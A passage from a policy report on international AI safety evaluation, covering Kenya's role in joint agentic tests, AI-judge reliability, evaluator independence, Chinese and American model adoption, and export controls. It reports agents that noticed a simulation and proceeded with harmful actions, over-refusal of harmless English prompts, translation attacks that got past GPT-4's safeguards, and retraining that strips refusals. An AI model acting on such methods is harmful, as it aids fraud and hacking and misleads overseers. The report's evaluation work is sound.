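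Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools an agent needed to attempt them. The tasks included impersonation and phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Kenya supplied about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and most of the rest came from public benchmarks. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's tasks brought regional risks into the test. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and people and AI judges scored them under Singapore's framework.

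The agents did badly in every language. A larger closed model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%. The report does not name either model. In Kiswahili, the closed model passed 51% and the open-weight model 20%. The open-weight model refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information in Kiswahili. The closed model passed all 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, while the open-weight model passed none.

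Two AI judges graded the agents, and they disagreed with human annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, one judge disagreed with Kenya's annotators about 30% of the time and the other about 38%. On tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, both disagreed roughly 45% of the time. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for more details, annotators counted that as a failure, but a judge could pass it because the agent had not finished.

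Some of this disagreement can be explained. The developer of one judge claims support only for English. Many of the tasks on sensitive information failed because a file path did not exist, and it is hard to say whether a broken task is safe. The institutes had also stopped showing annotators the judges' verdicts on the main spreadsheet, so the rise in disagreement from about 5% in the multilingual exercise may partly be due to a better method. Even so, an institute that relied on these judges alone, without Kiswahili speakers, would have misread about a third of the fraud results.

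The sample was small enough that a difference of 2 percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and each score again came from a single run. Translation was harder than before because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' computer code, and a tool could fail if they changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation and went ahead with harmful actions while warning against doing the same in real life.

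The cybersecurity strand examined how much the test set-up affects the score. The UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks. The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than the agent's instructions or tools did. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, and extra computing helped little beyond about a million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. That would help institutes with small budgets, but it may not apply to later models. The Network's 2026 guide refers readers to British research that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger computing budgets.

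### Other evidence from African languages

Research outside the Network has found similar problems in newer models. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, each in English and Kiswahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of them in English and none in Kiswahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

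The sentences were harmless, so the English refusals were mistakes and the Kiswahili answers were better in that respect. The result suggests that GPT-5.2's refusals depended on English terms such as "Black person" or "Asian person" rather than on the meaning of the request. Such a safeguard could also miss a dangerous request in Kiswahili, but the experiment did not test that. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time by translating harmful prompts into languages with little online text.

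Overall, the two models stereotyped about as often in Kiswahili as in English. The main exception was GPT-5.2's rate on race and ethnicity, which rose from 39% in English to 51% in Kiswahili. An AI judge made these classifications. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same judge on social media posts with known labels, its accuracy at spotting stress fell from 90% in English to 82% in Kiswahili. Google Translate produced the Kiswahili versions of the posts and the prompts, and native speakers found repeated errors in the prompts, so poor translation may explain part of any difference.

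Kiswahili is also a favorable case for an African language. It has more than 100 million speakers and official status in several countries, yet Zhang and colleagues report that it makes up only 0.01% of Common Crawl, a large web archive that developers use for training, compared with 42.6% for English. Most African languages have even less text. The Network has published no safety results for any of them, only the pilot's knowledge scores in Yoruba.

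### Who designs a test and who controls the resources

Adan and colleagues ask how much control African evaluators have over the tests they take part in, and divide that control into two kinds. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access it needs. They also distinguish setting a test's rules from contributing tasks or languages under someone else's rules, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks.

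They call the framework PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of the two kinds of authority. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use models and computers, including how long the permission lasts. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model. Independence means that the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without a supplier's approval.

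The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects, including Kenya's part in the multilingual and agentic exercises.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | African projects | Independence of the African side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or both sides | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two Network exercises; a Barcelona study of ultrasound scans; a Georgia Tech study of medical models | None or minimal for Kenya; not assessed for the medical studies |
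| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or the project used none | The language benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench; a Kenyan critique of a health benchmark; a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Partial for the benchmarks; limited to the analysis itself for the other two |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or partly | Lelapa AI and SAfriSenti in South Africa; Sunbird AI in Uganda | Partial for Lelapa; high for the others |

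In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries collected scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The African hospitals lacked the specialists and the authority to run the study themselves. Hardware was clearly not the obstacle, because the analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. By contrast, an African research community designed Uhura but relied on free credits from OpenAI to test the company's models. OpenAI also employed several of the co-authors and could have ended the access.

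SAfriSenti shows that a team can work independently on a small budget. South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and used their own computers, some paid cloud time and volunteer annotators. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours of high-end chip time for its speech recognition study.

Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. They concede that this is partly a matter of definition, because they define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests. Their ratings also depend on treating a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but a company's computing credits as only partly under its control. Sunbird's resources came from a grant, which runs out just as credits do. If grants counted the same as credits, SAfriSenti would be the only project with high independence.

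Neither Sunbird nor SAfriSenti tested a closed frontier model, which is a bigger limitation for AI safety. They worked on speech recognition and the sentiment of tweets, with models they had trained or adapted. They show that African teams can run rigorous evaluations, but not how such a team could examine a private model whose owner can refuse access.

### What the records show about Kenya and the other members

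Adan and colleagues coded the role of all ten members in the three exercises to find out whether Kenya's position was unusual. The table shows the two later exercises, because the report on the pilot names only the institutes that led it.

| Member | Main role in the multilingual exercise (with its cybersecurity strand) | Main role in the agentic exercise | Recorded as running models in |
|---|---|---|---|
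| Kenya | Annotation and analysis | Designed new tasks | Neither |
| Canada | Translation, annotation and analysis | Translation, annotation and analysis | Neither |
| United States | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part | Neither, though it did in the pilot |
| Japan | Led jointly with Singapore | Translation, annotation and analysis | Multilingual only |
| EU | Comments and analysis | Cybersecurity tests and analysis | Agentic only |
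| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts | Agentic only |
| South Korea | Translation, annotation and analysis | Designed new parts | Agentic only |
| Australia | Designed new parts | Designed new parts | Both |
| Singapore | Led | Led the strand on fraud and leaks | Both |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity strand | Led the cybersecurity strand | Both |

Kenya annotated answers in the multilingual exercise and then designed tasks in the agentic one, but there is no record of it running a model in either. Australia, France and South Korea were the other members that designed new parts of the agentic exercise without leading it, and all three also ran models.

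This finding rests on published reports, and Adan and colleagues warn that "not documented" means only that something went unreported. But the reports are fairly specific about who ran the tests. Seah and colleagues say that France and South Korea ran their own variations of Singapore's tests, and that the UK, the EU and Australia ran the cybersecurity evaluations. They list Kenya, Canada and South Korea as contributors to the cybersecurity analysis. Kenyan staff co-authored the reports on both exercises, so it would be odd for the reports to leave out any published tests that Kenya ran. The finding is therefore probably correct for these exercises.

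The reports are much weaker evidence of why Kenya ran no models. Canada, a rich country with strong AI research, didn't run any either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Japan ran its own tests in the multilingual exercise but none in the agentic one, though it presumably still could have. The members may have divided the work by expertise, and Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out whether members chose their roles or had to accept them.

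Roles also changed quickly. France, South Korea and the EU have no recorded model runs in the multilingual exercise, but all three ran models in the agentic exercise five months later. Kenya might have run models in a fourth exercise, but the Network has not published one. Kenya's institute may also have gained computing power since July 2025. Adan and colleagues report that it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated compute.

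Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the agentic tests or reuse what it had helped build. But Kenya would not need special permission to repeat the multilingual exercise, which used open-weight models and datasets and metrics that Singapore put on Moonshot for anyone to use. One of the models, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 54 gigabytes of memory and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, so Kenya could repeat that part of the exercise with a rented chip and an engineer. It could rerun the agentic tests on the closed model only if the developer kept its service open to Kenya.

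Engineers may be as scarce as chips. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside research groups that Australia drew on for the multilingual exercise. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct model access and lead part of a test, but this would help only if the institute had people to do the work.

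They also observe that the AI judges in the agentic exercise did worst in the languages whose speakers had the least control over the judges. India is not a member, so no Indian institute took part in the Hindi and Telugu tests. The records can't show that the lack of control caused the poor results, and the shortage of training text in these languages would produce the same pattern. But a Kenyan team that ran its own judge could at least have changed the judge's instructions when it saw the errors.

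### The Network's 2026 guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guide, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator uses existing tests.

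The Network asks evaluators to begin by stating why they are running the test and defining precisely what they want to measure. They should then check that a benchmark measures it, that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They should do a small trial run before the full one. They should also keep complete logs, report the uncertainty in their scores, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized the test.

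Two of the recommendations address weaknesses in the joint exercises. One is to run each question several times, whereas the published multilingual results and the agentic results on fraud and leaks came from single runs. The other is to compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. For Kiswahili, that requires Kiswahili speakers, whom most foreign evaluators lack but Kenya has.

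Another recommendation would be hard for a small institute to follow. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, and if they do so on the questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. The guide suggests reserving a few questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. In a set of 156 tasks, the size of the agentic exercise, that would leave 31 to 47 for the final test, and a single task would move the result by 2 or 3 percentage points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

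The guide leaves out much of what the Network's exercises tested. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, which were the subject of the multilingual exercise, or the problems specific to testing agents. It also excludes interpreting results and designing new evaluations, although Kenya's main contribution in 2025 was new tasks. In February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but the guide's procedures include no step for doing so. The reports on the exercises offer more help with this.

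The United States did not take part in the agentic exercise, but the guide builds mainly on a draft from NIST, a US agency, and refers readers to it throughout. The Network cannot impose the guide, yet a method that ten governments endorse is likely to influence what others accept as a proper test. Drafting that method therefore gives the United States influence over test design even in exercises it does not run.

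The guide gives evaluators with few resources some practical advice, such as weighing the number of questions and repeat runs against the budget. It leaves the harder issues open, including which steps they should put first and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice. The French institute has since tried to say which steps should come first. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the French advice that evaluators should first decide what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. They should then start with a light test, go deeper only if it reveals something, and state the limits in the report.

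A ministry choosing between two models for a health line in Kiswahili, for instance, could begin with a few dozen questions and have its own nurses grade the answers. Even a test that small would probably reveal a difference as large as the 31 points in the multilingual exercise. It would probably miss a rare but dangerous failure, so a good result would not rule one out.

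## January 2025 to December 2026: open-weight models and what each power offers Africa and Latin America

Before 2025, governments could already download capable open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which the Network tested in its pilot, but the strongest models were closed and American. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems step by step before answering and could compete with top American systems. DeepSeek offered R1 through a free chatbot and a paid programming interface, and published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone run, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions.

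R1 was cheap even for paying customers. In July 2025 it cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND. OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. At those prices, a health line that sent 100 million tokens a month and received 20 million back would have paid about $99 a month to DeepSeek or $360 to OpenAI. In the weeks after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025).

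The chatbot and the paid interface both run on DeepSeek's servers, so the company handles whatever users type and can cut them off, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. A government can avoid this dependence only by running the weights itself or paying a host it trusts. Nearly everyone could therefore use R1 as a cheap foreign service, but only those with chips and engineers could run it independently.

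### How much people use Chinese and American models

Wang and Siler-Evans used data from Similarweb, a company that samples web traffic, to estimate monthly visits to seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot services in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025. Visits to the Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. By August 2025 their share had fallen to about 6%, and the American services had about 93%.

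Some countries differed greatly from this average. In 2025 the Chinese services had more than a fifth of visits in 11 countries and more than a tenth in 30. The largest gains came in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. Poorer countries tended to have higher Chinese shares, which was not the case before R1. But the correlation with income per person is only −0.25, so income accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries.

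The RAND researchers considered other explanations but found little support for them. Price seemed unlikely to matter much to ordinary users, because about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported. China's diplomats had approached more countries about AI than America's had, earlier and more often, but the researchers doubted that diplomacy influences which chatbot people use. They concluded that poor performance had held Chinese models back until R1, but did not determine what drives users' choices now.

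Phones may partly explain DeepSeek's spread. In many places where DeepSeek is popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) adds that Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecom services, and estimates that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but its figures for Africa do not favor American companies.

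Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 18% of the market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026). These are shares of a small market. In early 2026, fewer than 8% of working-age Ethiopians used AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by iAfrica. If DeepSeek's 18% is a share of users, fewer than 1.5% of working-age Ethiopians used it.

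Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share in Cuba at 49%, but American services face restrictions there, so Cuba is a poor guide to Brazil or Mexico. Costa Rica was the only Latin American country in Microsoft's top 30 for overall AI use in late 2025, with 26.5% of working-age people using AI. El Salvador was among the countries where AI use grew fastest, with about a quarter more users in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

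| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits (Wang and Siler-Evans) | Visits to 20 chatbot services | Chinese services had 6% in August 2025 | Phone apps, programming interfaces and local copies |
| App downloads, cited by the same study | Installations on phones | DeepSeek had about a tenth of ChatGPT's and Gemini's combined total by June 2025 | Whether people keep using the app |
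| Text processed through OpenRouter, cited by the same study | Developers' use through one marketplace | Chinese models had about 16% in August 2025 | Most direct use of closed models |
| Microsoft's estimates | Use inferred from Microsoft's own products | DeepSeek had 18% in Ethiopia and 49% in Cuba in 2025 | People whose devices Microsoft cannot observe, except through adjustments |

China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), published in September, means different things for Lagos or Lima depending on whether "usage" refers to people, visits or text. The choice of measure can change which models lead, because an automated program can process more text in an hour than a person types into a chatbot in a year.

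Microsoft's data on AI use in general cover a longer period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. It starts with anonymous data from Microsoft products and adjusts for each country's devices and phone use. The adjustment probably matters more in Africa, where many people go online only by phone, than in Europe.

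Cheap Chinese models have not closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 13.1% in the Global South. A year later the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, although the share of people using AI rose by about a quarter in both groups.

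Much of the difference in AI use between North and South comes from internet access, and a free model does not help people who are offline. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives roughly 31% and 23%, a much smaller gap than in the population as a whole.

None of these sources reliably counts the copies that people run on their own machines, which matter most for governing open-weight models. Wang and Siler-Evans found only one rough indicator, which is that American and Chinese models were about level on Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

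### What a government can still check after release

Suppose a start-up in Lima downloads a Chinese model, retrains it to give health advice in Quechua and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company in Brazil. A clinic then finds that the model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The Chinese developer can correct its next version but cannot change the start-up's copy. The start-up can retrain that copy, the cloud company can switch it off, and the clinic can stop using it. If the start-up published its version, other people may be using it without knowing about the error.

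Responsibility thus moves to the people who adapt and host the model. They do not always have the knowledge they need, because they rarely have the training data and may not know which tests the developer ran.

Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting the same weights that its other skills depend on. Someone who trains it further on examples of harmful answers can undo the refusals and keep most of the skills. A company can also weaken the safeguards by accident if it retrains a model for a harmless purpose and doesn't test them again.

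Sometimes an open-weight model has few safeguards to remove. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, on simulated company networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi performed as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts so that it can block dangerous requests. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the institute did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42.

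The results came out about five weeks after Moonshot published the weights, too late to affect whether attackers would have the model. They could still help a bank or a ministry decide which systems to protect first.

Governments can still act at several points after release:

| Check | What a government can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run the exact version that local users will get, in their languages, and repeat the test after each retraining | Rare failures, and versions that nobody submits |
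| Procurement terms | Make suppliers name the original model, the version and the host, and share test results | Anyone who doesn't sell to the government |
| Duties on hosts | Make cloud companies record which models they run, warn customers and switch off dangerous versions | Foreign hosts and people with their own computers |
| Incident reports | Collect failures by version and host, and alert others who run the same one | Failures that users don't notice or don't report |

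An open-weight model is in one way easier to test than a closed model, because its files stay the same until someone edits them, while a developer can change a closed model overnight. A tester can calculate a digital fingerprint of the files, and a clinic can check that its copy has the same one. This proves only that the files match, and the system can still behave differently depending on the instructions the clinic gives the model or the tools it connects.

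Procurement is probably the best place for a small country to start, because a government can set conditions for its own contracts without new power over foreign companies. The United States is doing something similar. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through the USAi platform.

Duties on companies that host AI models affect more users, but few African and Latin American countries have large hosts of their own. A government can require a local company to use a host that keeps records, even if the host is abroad. EU law also places some duties on companies that substantially modify a general-purpose model. None of these measures affects a criminal with a private copy of a model, so a country also needs ordinary defenses such as patched software and fraud controls.

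Australia, Germany and the United States have all tried to restrict DeepSeek over alleged security risks, ClickOrlando reports. A government can block the app or keep it off officials' phones, but blocking the model's weights is much harder because another company can run them under a different name.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

Few institutions have tested Chinese models as regularly as CAISI, which by August 2026 had assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, among others. Most African and Latin American governments cannot run comparable tests themselves, so CAISI's results are useful to them. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI.

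NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* on May 1. It combined the model's results into a single measure of capability and estimated how long ago American models had reached the same level. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* puts the gap at about eight months. Even so, V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

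CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice the average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models since January 2026. The difference doesn't prove that CAISI is biased, because the two use different tests, and Epoch AI follows the best open-weight model at each point while CAISI tested one model. If Chinese developers train for well-known public tests, less familiar questions would also produce a longer lag. But a minister who reads only CAISI's figure would think that rivals have more time to prepare than Epoch AI's figure implies.

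The test of Kimi K3 was quicker. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute, came out on July 23. The two institutes published results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi and an average of 76.2% for top American models that the assessment did not name.

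By December, the UK institute had found that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Mythos 5. The July and December tests used different tasks and different American models, so comparing them does not show how much Kimi improved. Still, a government that relied on the reassuring July result to plan its defenses would have needed a new assessment within five months.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants even faster assessments and has proposed that the Commerce Department publish one on national security within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. According to its report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, above a human average of 22.6%. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026) published a translation and, in its introduction, called the report an American projection and not objective fact.

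There are good reasons to doubt the center's neutrality. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports and enforces export controls on chips. NIST's stated aims in the Network include countering authoritarian influence. Almost any result can also serve American policy, because a low score for a Chinese model is a reason to buy American models and a high score is a reason to restrict the Chinese one.

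The direction of the results is therefore poor evidence either way, and the method matters more. In the method's favor, the center worked with a British institute on Kimi K3 and published error bars with the scores. A weakness is that it did not name the American models. Once Kimi's weights are public, an institute in Nairobi or São Paulo with enough computing power and access to the questions can repeat the Kimi test, but it cannot check the American average without knowing which models were included.

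Some suspicions are also hard to settle with any test. The House committee argues that Chinese models may differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is equally possible for American models. A government could rely less on any one tester by asking for the test questions and full logs, and having its own specialists repeat a sample of the tests. Singapore or Kenya, which have no frontier developers to protect, could do this for both Chinese and American models.

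### What each power supplies and who can withdraw it

American assistance increasingly takes the form of exports. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed exporting "full-stack" packages of hardware, software and models. In *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion piece sympathetic to the program, Ratna says that the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank are arranging finance to make the packages easier to buy. Ratna also reports that American officials want to include companies from partner countries, and that Microsoft plans to invest about $50 billion in AI infrastructure across the Global South by 2030.

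A package can give a country better chips and models than it could assemble alone. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) warns that such a package also risks treating countries as clients rather than partners. A buyer that gets its chips, cloud service and model from the same country will find it hard to replace just one of them.

US chip rules add uncertainty because they can change with each administration. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including most of Africa and Latin America. The Trump administration dropped it in May. Washington also attaches political conditions to its partnerships. *As the US and China form AI blocs* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that the State Department says a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while seriously taking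 part in initiatives with "a competing vision" for AI. Kazakhstan has nevertheless joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

China offers a wider mix of finance, training, equipment and models. Chan and Tang cite the research group AidData, which found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya were among the top recipients. "Enable" is a broad category, so this finding does not show how much of the money paid for AI itself.

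At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Li Xiuquan of a Chinese state research institute described training exchanges and about 30,000 public datasets on offer, and mentioned an AI plan for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure program, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Li also invited developing countries to help shape AI governance. However, the one three-year training program Li described is for Southeast Asia.

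The terms depend heavily on what China supplies. A published model comes with a license but no contract, while a ready-made surveillance or "smart city" system comes with a supplier who maintains it. Aspen Digital argues that such systems can be used quickly but create lasting dependence, because Chinese firms put more effort into deployment than into local development. The House committee calls open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence too, and says the phase of making money from it has already begun. It compares the releases to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked.

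The comparison with Huawei equipment fits ready-made AI systems better than open weights. A carrier with Huawei equipment needed Huawei for parts and updates, but a ministry with a copy of Moonshot's Kimi model can hire anyone to maintain it. The ministry depends on Moonshot only for the next version, although switching to a competitor's model could still take a lot of work.

Europe offers computing time and investment on a smaller scale. In June 2025 Italy and the UNDP launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 had endorsed. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the hub and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium, awarded 1.5 million hours on graphics chips to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). An equal split would give each about 11,500 hours, enough to run one chip continuously for almost 16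 months. Most of one group in the UNDP's Zindi study could afford two hours a day, a rate at which 11,500 hours would last almost 16 years.

This is valuable for a start-up, but the whole award equals only about 170 chips running for a year. The projects focus on climate, food security and voice AI in local languages. The stated purposes did not include testing frontier models, although similar computing time would let an institute such as Kenya's run its own evaluations. Amazon and Microsoft also supplied credits, so part of this European offer depends on American companies.

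Other plans from Nairobi are still mostly targets. The UNDP, the hub and the African Development Bank began designing an initiative intended to raise up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. The Italian group Harmonic Innovation announced an initial €50 million for investments. The EU also has a partnership with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy.

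India contributes its experience of building digital public services for hundreds of millions of people. Techarena reports that after the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kenya, India and Italy announced a joint plan for 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030, which are meant to be reusable ways of bringing AI into farming, health, education and public services. India's EkStep Foundation leads the work with Kenya's digital ministry and Italy's industry ministry. The priority is voice systems in African languages, and the partners promise data ownership rules that follow local law. Because Kenya helps design the plan, it has more influence than it would as the buyer of a finished package.

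The Gulf states are both customers and suppliers. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), Chinese companies built data centers and telecom networks there for nearly a decade before the United States began using chip sales to win the region over. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) counts the Gulf states, India and China among those widening the choices for other developing countries.

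A Gulf service may still depend on both the United States and China. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. An African customer of a platform like this would keep access to the model if relations with China broke down, because the Saudi company already has the weights. But new American limits on chips could prevent the service from growing.

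| Supplier | Main offer | Terms | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, cloud services, closed models and export finance | Commercial contracts, chip rules and political conditions | Washington, the lender or the company |
| China | Open-weight models, datasets, training, equipment, grants and loans | Open licenses for published weights; contracts or loans for the rest | Nobody, for weights already downloaded; the supplier, lender or Beijing for the rest |
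| Italy, with the UNDP | Computing hours, cloud credits, training and investment | Awards to selected projects | Cineca, the cloud companies or investors |
| India, with Kenya and Italy | Methods for public services and voice AI | Joint design | Any partner can stop contributing |
| Gulf states | Computing and AI platforms | Mostly commercial | The Gulf company, or Washington by limiting new chips |

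Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are trying to achieve partial sovereignty through local data infrastructure and models trained on local languages and legal systems, according to *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy.

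### Two shocks to supply in 2026

In mid-2026, amid growing concern in Washington about models that can hack, the US government put a hold on Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. The executive order issued that same month described testing before release as voluntary. A foreign government that had read only the order would have underestimated how far Washington was willing to intervene.

A hold on a closed model affects everyone the developer stops serving, because no customer has a copy. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Chan and Tang that even countries such as the UK and Germany have access that "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Kenya or Peru would have less influence over such a decision than either. The hold may have been justified on safety grounds, and a country with weak cyber defenses could benefit from a delay. But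 its government would still want a warning and time to switch models before a public service stopped working.

The second shock came from China, which until then had seemed the more open supplier. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's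 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under this draft, a ministry that has already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it, and a student in Accra can still open DeepSeek's chatbot. Governments face a greater risk if they want a Chinese company to install an unpublished model in a local data center, the sort of ready-made system that Chinese firms promote abroad. Future open-weight models, though described as "exempt," would still need a license through a simplified process, so Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a model it considered too capable.

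A government can prepare for both kinds of interruption by keeping a tested open-weight model and enough rented or local computing power to run its most important services. It would have to rehearse the switch, since instructions and tools written for one model often work badly with another. The reserve model would also fall behind newer ones. At the pace of progress in late 2026, a model stored in July could be much less capable than the best open-weight model by December. Local engineers would also have to find and fix the reserve model's faults themselves.

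## August 2024 to December 2026: the EU's rules for general-purpose models and their effect abroad

The US and Chinese governments can hold back a model because companies in their countries build it. The EU has few frontier developers, so it relies on control of its market. Any company, wherever it is based, has to follow the AI Act if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

Much of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, before anyone has decided how to use it. Thousands of products can use the same model, and the firms that build them usually can't see how the developer trained it. It is also easier to fix a fault once in the model than separately in every product.

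The AI Act uses training compute to identify the models whose developers face the heaviest duties, and a code of practice written with industry sets out how companies can meet those duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand information, test models and impose fines for the whole EU. Authorities in each member country enforce most of the Act's other rules.

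| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on some practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over models; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
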